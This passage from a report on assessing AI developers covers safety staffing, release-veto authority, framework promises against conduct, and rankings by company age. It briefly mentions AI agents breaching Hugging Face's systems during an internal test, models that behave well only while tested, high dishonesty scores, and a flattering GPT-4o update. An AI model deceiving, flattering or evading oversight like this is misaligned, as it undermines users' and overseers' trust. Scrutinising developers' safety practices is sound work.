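| Staff left for everything else | 8 short | 87 |

Company A could drop the watch and let its testers take turns on call at home, but it would still need eight people, and it has only five. The minimum of thirteen is 13% of company A's workforce and about 0.25% of company B's. A company that devotes 5% of its staff to safety needs 260 employees to reach thirteen.

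Company B probably has more models and far more users to watch, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well staffed it is. Its hundred people may be far too few for the work. The inspector should therefore compare the staff with a list of the work, and treat any task without a named person as undone.

A small developer can buy some of its testing from outside groups. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it used several, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests of dangerous abilities before releasing its model. Outside testers are scarce. METR chose not to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity, so a start-up that asks for testing a month before launch may not find an available tester. A developer that uses outside testers still needs its own staff to understand the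 results and act on them.

### Reporting lines and the power to delay a release

After counting the full-time safety staff, the inspector should ask who leads them and whom that person reports to. A safety lead who reports to the head of product needs permission from the person whose launch is at stake. Reporting to the chief executive is better, but chief executives want launches too, so the lead should also be able to go to the board without asking permission. At a company of twenty, where everybody reports to the chief executive, the reporting line matters less, and a board member assigned to hear safety objections would be more useful.

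A reviewer should also check whether the safety lead can delay a release without anyone else's approval. The company should have a written rule that names who signs off, who can overrule them and where the decision is recorded. Not all established developers meet this standard. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

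One argument for letting executives overrule safety staff is that somebody has to answer for the whole company. Another is that a safety lead with an absolute veto could block a product for months on weak grounds. As a compromise, a company could let the safety lead delay a release by, say, two weeks, and allow only the board to shorten the delay. That is enough time to repeat a doubtful test, and executives would still make the final decision.

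The rule should also cover use inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of its model had finished after many of its teams already had access. The agents that got into Hugging Face's systems were running in an internal test, so a veto limited to public releases would not have stopped them.

Finally, the inspector should ask whether the safety lead has ever delayed a release. The company can list its releases over the past two years with the planned date, the date of the safety sign-off and the actual date. A sign-off dated after the public announcement is a bad sign. If no release was late, the models may all have passed comfortably, or the lead may have stopped objecting. The inspector can also ask when the safety and product leads last disagreed about a launch, and what happened next. A safety lead who can't recall a single disagreement over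 ten launches probably isn't questioning them very hard.

OpenAI's record is mixed on whether safety concerns can delay a release. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and released it the following month. The chief executive announced the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety lead could have imposed it. Earlier that year, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. In the survey, it cited the withdrawal as proof that it can roll back a model quickly. But OpenAI said at the time that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off before release, and that it went ahead because users in trials liked the model. The testers evidently lacked the authority to delay the release.

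### xAI's safety team

The evidence about xAI ranges from well-documented public resignations to claims that no court has tested. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that the cofounders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced on 9 and 10 February 2026 that they were leaving. Ba had led both research and safety. Their exits brought the number of founders who had left to six of twelve, and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. The reasons were unclear. xAI was merging with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and mergers often prompt people to leave.

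xAI had already lost much of its safety leadership. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation for the Washington Post, reported that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December 2025. That was a few weeks before users began producing sexualised images with Grok in large numbers. According to the blog Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, none of the three gave a reason. The timing is suggestive, but it can't establish that they left over the image tools or that they would have stopped them.

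The only headcount comes from two anonymous people, who told the Post that the team in charge of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Siddiqui and colleagues also reported that safety staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with concerns, as one would expect if the team was that small.

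xAI also had hundreds of "AI tutors", who labelled Grok's answers to improve them. A generous count could include them as safety staff, because labelling can teach a model to refuse. Former employees told the Post that in 2025 some of this work involved training Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Job titles are therefore a poor guide, and the inspector should ask a few people what they did last week.

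Two former employees made stronger claims to The Verge. Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, quoted one who had left earlier that year as saying "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let the safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review, and that Musk regarded safety as censorship. Both were anonymous, and Field gives no documents to confirm their claims about reviews. She did find that the organisation chart Musk shared after the departures mentioned no safety team.

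Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeat these statements, but both rely on The Verge's interviews and add no new witnesses. The Decoder also includes Musk's explanation that some people had to go in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution".

Musk answered the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). That reply doesn't contradict the claim that xAI lacked a dedicated team. The position has some merit, since some factories let any worker stop the production line, but this works only if workers actually do so and managers don't punish them for it. An inspector could ask ten randomly chosen xAI engineers when each last held back a change on safety grounds. Even if all ten had good answers,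 the company would still need specialists, because few engineers know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives the same sequence of events. Both articles draw on his complaint, so the reason for the dismissal remains an allegation.

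Kim repeated his account at a New York City Council hearing in October. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), he testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also claims that the company pressed him to bypass safety features. A SpaceX government-relations manager at the hearing said she did not know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the manager was lying, but Kang does not record any proof from Menin. At a company of that size, the manager quite possibly did not know about one engineer.

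Kim has interests of his own. He is seeking damages, he filed the suit three days before SpaceX's planned share listing, and he now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the risks he says xAI ignored. None of this makes his account false. People who care about safety are the most likely to raise objections and to look for safety work afterwards.

His complaint also conflicts with The Verge's account of Musk's role. One of The Verge's sources blamed Musk for making the model less restrained, whereas Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba flouted his instructions. If Kim is right, Musk's support for testing had little effect because Ba, the manager between him and the staff, did not share it. Ba's dual role would have made this worse. An inspector can mark that arrangement down without waiting for a verdict, because an employee who took objections about a model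 to the head of safety was taking them to the head of research, who was also responsible for finishing the model.

### After the merger with SpaceX

xAI started to rebuild the team after the scandal over sexualised images. Siddiqui and colleagues found advertisements for new safety roles, including an engineer to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. An advertisement for xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, based in Bastrop, Texas, no longer accepts applications, though that could mean the company either filled the post or withdrew it. The same advertisement describes a "flat organizational structure" in which leadership goes to those who show initiative. In a structure like that, a new safety manager would need written authority, because the job title alone might carry no weight.

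As of 3 June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence, the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a failed safety test to the decision to release a model. The company has since pointed to test results. SpaceX claims that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of how well models block malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity, as reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

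If those scores hold up, somebody at the company has done competent work on refusals, and it would be wrong to keep saying that xAI does no safety work. But SpaceX did not announce how many people did that work or whether any of them could have delayed the launch. The Post's figure of two or three predates the merger, so a customer should ask for a new one.

### Staff losses at OpenAI

Established developers have lost safety staff as well, and OpenAI's losses were larger in absolute terms. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to new products. That October the company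 disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for highly capable AI.

According to LongtermWiki, OpenAI lost 14 of about 30 safety researchers in 2024. The figure probably comes from a former employee's estimate and should be treated as approximate. Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because members can move to other groups. By 2026, OpenAI's survey answer listed subteams for alignment evaluations, interpretability and oversight, all close to what the Superalignment team had studied. The answer doesn't show whether as many people were doing this work.

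David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The company could support that reply by naming the releases it slowed and the person who asked for the delay. Robinson's departure matters outside the company because customers and regulators depend on the safety reports for much of what they know about the models.

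A safety group of thirty that loses fourteen people still has sixteen who know how the tests work, but in a team of two or three, a single resignation can remove the only person who does. Counts of public resignations have the same bias as counts of public incidents, since a new entrant that never set up a safety team has no safety staff who could resign.

The inspector should instead ask who has led safety work in the past two years, when each one left, when a successor started and who did the job in between. A gap of a month is normal, but if a company released a major model during a gap of six months, the inspector should find out who signed it off. Two or three of the people who left are also worth interviewing, though the company may first have to release them from any agreement not to criticise it. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing such an agreement. If a developer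 refuses to waive one for a confidential interview, the inspector has good reason to keep asking.

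## Reading a published safety framework against conduct

Former employees can tell an inspector whether a company followed its own rules, but the inspector first has to know what the rules were. The company's safety framework should contain most of its rules for severe risks.

### The parts of a framework

A framework usually starts with the risks the company tests for, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each risk, it sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. It then lists safeguards for each threshold, such as limits on what the model will answer or protection of its weights from theft. The last part names the people who judge the test results and decide whether to release the model.

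METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how these parts fit together at OpenAI. Biological and chemical weapons are one of OpenAI's three risk categories. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and its leaders decide whether to release the model.

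A lot depends on the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides how to apply both. Its threshold for AI that improves itself is more definite. A model crosses it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

METR compared twelve frameworks and found that all of them cover safeguards on released models, nine cover thresholds, and eight cover conditions for halting development. These counts only measure whether a framework covers a subject. For example, METR includes xAI among the nine, but the passage it quotes is about thresholds that xAI "may utilize".

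### Marking the promises

A reader can analyse a framework by marking every sentence in which the company says what it will do, and separately marking every "may", "where relevant" or "as appropriate". Beside each promise, the reader then notes what evidence would show that the company had broken it. If no evidence could show this, the promise should be grouped with the "may" sentences.

| Developer and date | What it wrote, in short | How firm | Evidence to look for |
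|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | A model must lie in fewer than half the cases on a named test before release | Firm and measurable | The figure in the model card |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Outsiders check about once a year whether it followed its procedures | Firm, but covers procedure only | The reviewer's name and report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It halts development of a model at the "Critical" level until safeguards exist | Firm, but OpenAI judges the level | Test results and a record of the decision |
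| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may update its safety case if it thinks this necessary | Discretionary | None, because it can't break this promise |
| xAI, June 2026 | It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Sounds firm, but has no measure | The criteria it applied |

In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) also lists four steps for a serious incident. It "may" cut off the accounts involved, "may" shut the system down and "may" review what went wrong. The only step it says it will take is to send the authorities a report when the law requires one.

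Some promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 framework let it lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same level of danger without them, and Google DeepMind's allows a similar comparison. One argument for this is that a company that holds back alone may lose business to a less careful rival without making anybody safer. But outsiders can't check such a promise without knowing a lot about the rival's model, and if every company makes the same exception, standards can fall across the whole industry at the same time.

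The inspector should also save a copy of each version. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the newer one mentions only "historical rates". The newer version also replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". Revisions can also add protection. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework page to announce a lower set of thresholds, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

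Finally, a company may have two safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate one to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI states that its original framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A customer who relies on a promise should check which document contains it.

### The Seoul commitments

Many of these frameworks exist because of a promise made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later.

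Nine days after the Paris summit opened, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, announced that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept their promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that fell short. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

When SaferAI wrote its study, in about March 2026, six signatories had still not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now Z.ai. The study does not mention the remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung. Any of the six may have published since, so a buyer should check a company's own site before judging it for not publishing.

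The omission matters more at Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai, which continued to compete by releasing new models, than at Inflection or 01.AI. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to business software, and 01.AI reportedly stopped training very large models early in 2025.

Mistral may have filed a safety framework privately without publishing it. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but generally don't have to publish the full text. The accurate description of Mistral's position is therefore "no published framework". A large customer can ask Mistral for a copy under a confidentiality agreement. Until someone outside has read it, a filed framework should get no credit for its contents. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's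 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 25% if it partly covers the subject with few details, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than wording such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

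| Developer | Overall | Governance | Safeguards and monitoring | Identifying risks | Setting limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
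| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose a standard that no AI company has met. It is more useful to compare them with what companies already promise. A developer that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, because at least one company has already written a good version of most of the rules. A new developer could adopt many of these. Setting limits is harder. Copying the best passages would score only 39% there, and companies may not yet know how to set them well.

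xAI's row is lopsided. It scored above the median for identifying risks and setting limits, and SaferAI considered its account of the steps towards a biological weapon the best in the industry. But it came last for safeguards, with 0% for protecting its weights because it gave no details. Amazon got 74% for the same subject after nearly three pages that name its encryption standards.

Cohere's score of 8% partly reflects a disagreement about which risks matter. The company argues that research on AI escaping control is too immature to rely on, and its framework concentrates on harms such as malware and discrimination. Anyone who shares that view will find the score too harsh.

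Gaps of a point or two in SaferAI's ratings mean nothing, because the scoring involves judgement. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI scored only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document can score lower than a careless one with a long document. It also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work.

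SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the framework that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score, so others can check them, but G42's third place still deserves some caution. Leaving G42 out does not change the median but could lower the 54%, because G42 has the top mark on several criteria, including outside audits.

Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that no longer commits the company to pausing on its own if its safeguards fall short, and SaferAI has not scored the new version. Google DeepMind and xAI have also revised their frameworks since they were scored.

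### xAI's promises and its releases

xAI is a good test of words against conduct because it set numerical limits and then published results. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and its limits were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". In the version of 20 February, xAI (2025) again promised an update within three months.

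The company missed that 10 May deadline, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). In July it released Grok 4 without a model card. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally. xAI published the final framework and a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after releasing the model.

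In the final version of its framework, xAI (2025) dropped the draft's limits on a model's knowledge of pathogens and hacking, along with a promise to have outsiders attack its safeguards. It also changed the emergency steps it "would" take to steps it "may" take. The draft's numerical limits were only examples, so xAI did not break a rule by removing them. It also had a reasonable case for removing them in biology, because it said it would block dangerous questions however capable the model was.

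Two numerical limits remained. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In one MASK question, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model counts as lying if its answer contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally.

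On 26 August, six days after publishing these limits, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Readers can also use the card to compare the model with the example limits in the February draft.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory problems) | 15% | 28.7% |
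| WMDP, biology (hazardous knowledge) | 65% | 72.0% |
| BioLP-bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 20% | 19.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 22.5% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 62.1% |
| MASK (dishonesty) | 50% | 71.9% |

The model exceeded four of the six limits in the draft. The comparison is rough, because xAI removed the safeguards before testing the model's abilities, and the draft did not make clear whether the limits applied with or without safeguards. Grok 4 was stronger than Grok Code Fast 1 on all five tests of ability, so xAI would have had trouble releasing Grok 4 under limits like these.

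The MASK result exceeded a limit that was in force. xAI said in the card that the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant. The framework contained no exception for coding models. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

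The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK tests whether a model will lie when told to promote something, which has little to do with whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave well until the test is over. These are strong objections to MASK as a safety test, but they don't excuse xAI for exceeding the limit, because xAI chose both the test and the limit.

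Later models came closer to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives dishonesty rates for that model of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. xAI offered both modes, and its framework did not specify which one counted, so this was arguably a second breach. Gallagher reports an "honesty rate" of 49% for Grok 4.1 in its reasoning mode, but the figure makes sense only as a dishonesty rate, which would be just below the threshold. The 47% and 49% results may be so near the limit by chance, or xAI may have trained its models until they passed.

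The AI Lab Watch post also describes a test of the company's claims. A week after xAI announced safeguards for Grok 4, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve gas. It later began to refuse. The post also reports that xAI removed the name of an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, from the Grok 4 card without changing the card's date.

In December 2025, xAI rewrote the framework to comply with California's new law and kept both limits (xAI, 2025). It also named some protections for its weights, such as encryption and monitoring. The June 2026 version has no numerical limits. It is better in other ways, because xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says its security goal covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. But an outsider could prove the 2025 breach from two public documents, and could not prove a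 similar breach of the new text that way. xAI has not explained why it removed the numbers. It may still use them internally, and an inspector should ask for them.

The company, which now publishes its cards as SpaceXAI, has become more open about individual models. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 went on sale on 9 July without a card, though one now exists. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists changes made five days after the first version, including corrected MASK results. This disclosure is an improvement on the unannounced edit of a year earlier.

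### Disputed promises at established developers

Established developers have also released models in ways that seemed to conflict with their frameworks. Gallagher describes two cases from February 2026. In one, OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted having no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear.

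Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini model. Deep Think's score on a difficult puzzle test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new risk tests after a material improvement. The company first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had done more testing. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

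Both cases depend on how a rule is interpreted, whereas xAI's own model card reported a result above the company's limit. This was easy to spot because the limit was a number. A reviewer who counts only proven breaches will favour companies with vague frameworks, so vagueness should also count against a company.

Anthropic changed its rule instead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original framework, said the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting to them could mean a costly pause. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. His argument deserves weight, because a strict promise does little good if it leads a company to test less honestly. Outside testing would also reduce the pressure, and the company could then keep the promise. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, so customers can at least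 judge them.

### Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a framework. 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai did sign, so a reviewer should not treat the five alike merely because they are all Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral as well as DeepSeek.

Chinese developers must also follow rules that a reader will miss by searching only for company frameworks. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the content. The measures exempt companies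 that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explained how to do the assessment. It specified a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a refusal rate of at least 95% on a sample of them. That is almost the same threshold as xAI's limit of 1 in 20, but xAI's limit was about biological and chemical weapons. The Chinese document listed 31 risks, most of them to do with content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

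Chinese chatbot providers had to pass a check while American developers were still making voluntary promises. Outsiders can learn little from the check about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or how well the company protects unreleased weights. The authorities publish the names of registered services without the test results, so outsiders can't use registration to compare companies. The check also covers the service in China, while a foreign company that downloads an open-weight model runs it without the provider's filters.

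DeepSeek published some safety results in material accompanying its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. A foreign customer can ask any Chinese developer for the assessment it prepared for registration and for any tests on weapons and cyberattacks. A customer that plans to run the weights itself should repeat the most important tests on its own machines, in the languages its users speak.

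## Deciding whether newer developers lag systematically

The best-known new entrants rank behind the leading developers in every published comparison that includes them. Several old and wealthy companies do too, and the evidence that newness itself is the cause is weak. The comparisons also cover safety much better than security. Three sets of scores are detailed enough to sort by company age: the Future of Life Institute's grades, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, and a study of companies' promises to the White House. The correlations and averages by age below are this report's calculations from those scores and the companies' founding years.

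### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, an F is worth 0, and neighbouring grades such as D and D+ are 0.3 apart. No company got more than a C+.

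| Developer | Founded | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Age rank (oldest first) | Score rank, July | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
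| xAI | 2023 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 2023 | – | 0.33 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other, with values near 0 if they are unrelated. Here a positive number means older companies do better. The squared differences in rank for July add up to 56, which gives 1 − (6 × 56) ÷ (9 × 80), or 0.53. Some founding years are debatable, but dating Alibaba from 1999 or Google DeepMind from Google's founding in 1998 still gives a result between 0.49 and 0.59.

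With only nine companies, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about one time in seven even if age and score were unrelated. The whole effect also comes from the three companies founded in 2023, which got the only failing grades. Among the other six, the correlation reverses to −0.54, because Anthropic is the youngest and came first, while Meta and Alibaba are the oldest and trail. Still, the chance of those three companies filling the last three places by luck is only one in 84, so the July grades give some support to the idea that new entrants lag.

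That support looks weaker when compared with the Future of Life Institute's previous index, from December 2025. It covered the same companies except Mistral, and the correlation was −0.23, slightly in favour of younger firms. For the same eight companies in July, it was 0.35. Their order by age did not change in those seven months, so something else must have changed the grades.

Most of the change came from xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth. The reviewers criticised xAI for the sexualised images made with Grok, and the Institute had just added an indicator for how companies handle major incidents. For the first time, xAI also did not return the Institute's survey. These facts concern only one company in one year. An investor who judged companies by their founding dates in December would have trusted Alibaba over xAI, although Alibaba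 came last.

The scores in the lower half are also close together. In December the bottom five companies were within 0.19 points, less than one grade step. In July the widest gap was 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta, while only 0.22 points separated Alibaba from xAI. The index therefore separates three leaders from everyone else much more clearly than it separates old companies from new ones.

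Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other views might have given higher grades overall, but it is less clear that it would have ranked the developers differently. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, because businesses using them decide how to adapt them and can add their own safety controls.

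Mistral's argument has some force for a bank with its own engineers. But Z.ai and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models, and both got a C− for current harms, where Mistral got an F. That grade is based partly on outsiders' tests of the models, so it depends less than the other grades on what a company chooses to publish. Mistral and DeepSeek did markedly worse than the rest on those tests, which is probably the best evidence that some new entrants have a real safety shortfall as well as sparse documentation. Even in this area, a developer's age doesn't reliably predict its grade, since Meta got the same D− as DeepSeek.

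The Institute did not grade the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Its grades are therefore evidence about safety debt, and an investor worried about theft of the weights needs other evidence.

### Companies that never published a framework

SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks have almost no correlation with the developers' founding years (−0.01). Anthropic (2021) scored highest and Cohere (2019) lowest, while Microsoft (1975) and xAI (2023) were two points apart in the middle.

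However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could only score frameworks that existed. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including those that had published no framework.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Had not published | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded in 2019 or later | Anthropic, Cohere, Magic, xAI | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | – |
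| Founded before 2019 | Amazon, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI | – | IBM, Samsung |

Four of the ten younger signatories had published a safety framework, compared with eight to ten of the ten older ones, depending on whether IBM and Samsung count. METR says IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. With so few companies, whether these two count affects how surprising the gap is. Chance alone would produce the resulting gap or a larger one about one time in six if neither counts, and about one time in ninety if both do.

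The comparison also depends on the choice of cut-off year. With a 2021 cut-off, three of seven younger signatories had published, compared with nine to eleven of thirteen older ones. Excluding Inflection and 01.AI, which no longer compete to build the largest models, raises the younger group's share from four of ten to four of eight. Each change narrows the gap but does not close it.

These missing companies explain why SaferAI's scores seem unrelated to age. Most of the younger signatories published no framework, so they couldn't be graded. If each of the six that published nothing gets a score of 0%, the correlation between age and score rises from −0.01 to 0.49. Zero is too harsh for a company such as Mistral, which may have given European regulators a framework that the public can't read. Still, a buyer who looks only at rankings of published frameworks will see just the better-behaved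 younger companies and think the whole group is doing well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, so neither correlation includes them.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and guarding model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if the team found evidence in its own publications by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

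OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple signed a year later than most. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

A company's age makes much less difference than its membership of the Forum. The four start-ups founded since 2019 are Anthropic (80%), Cohere (43%), and Inflection and Stability AI (37% each). They average 49%, against 55% for the other twelve companies. Without Anthropic their average falls to 39%, so any conclusion about start-ups in general depends heavily on one unusual company.

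| | Founded in 2019 or later | Founded earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 80.0% (Anthropic only) | 73.3% (five companies) |
| Other companies | 38.9% (three companies) | 41.4% (seven companies) |

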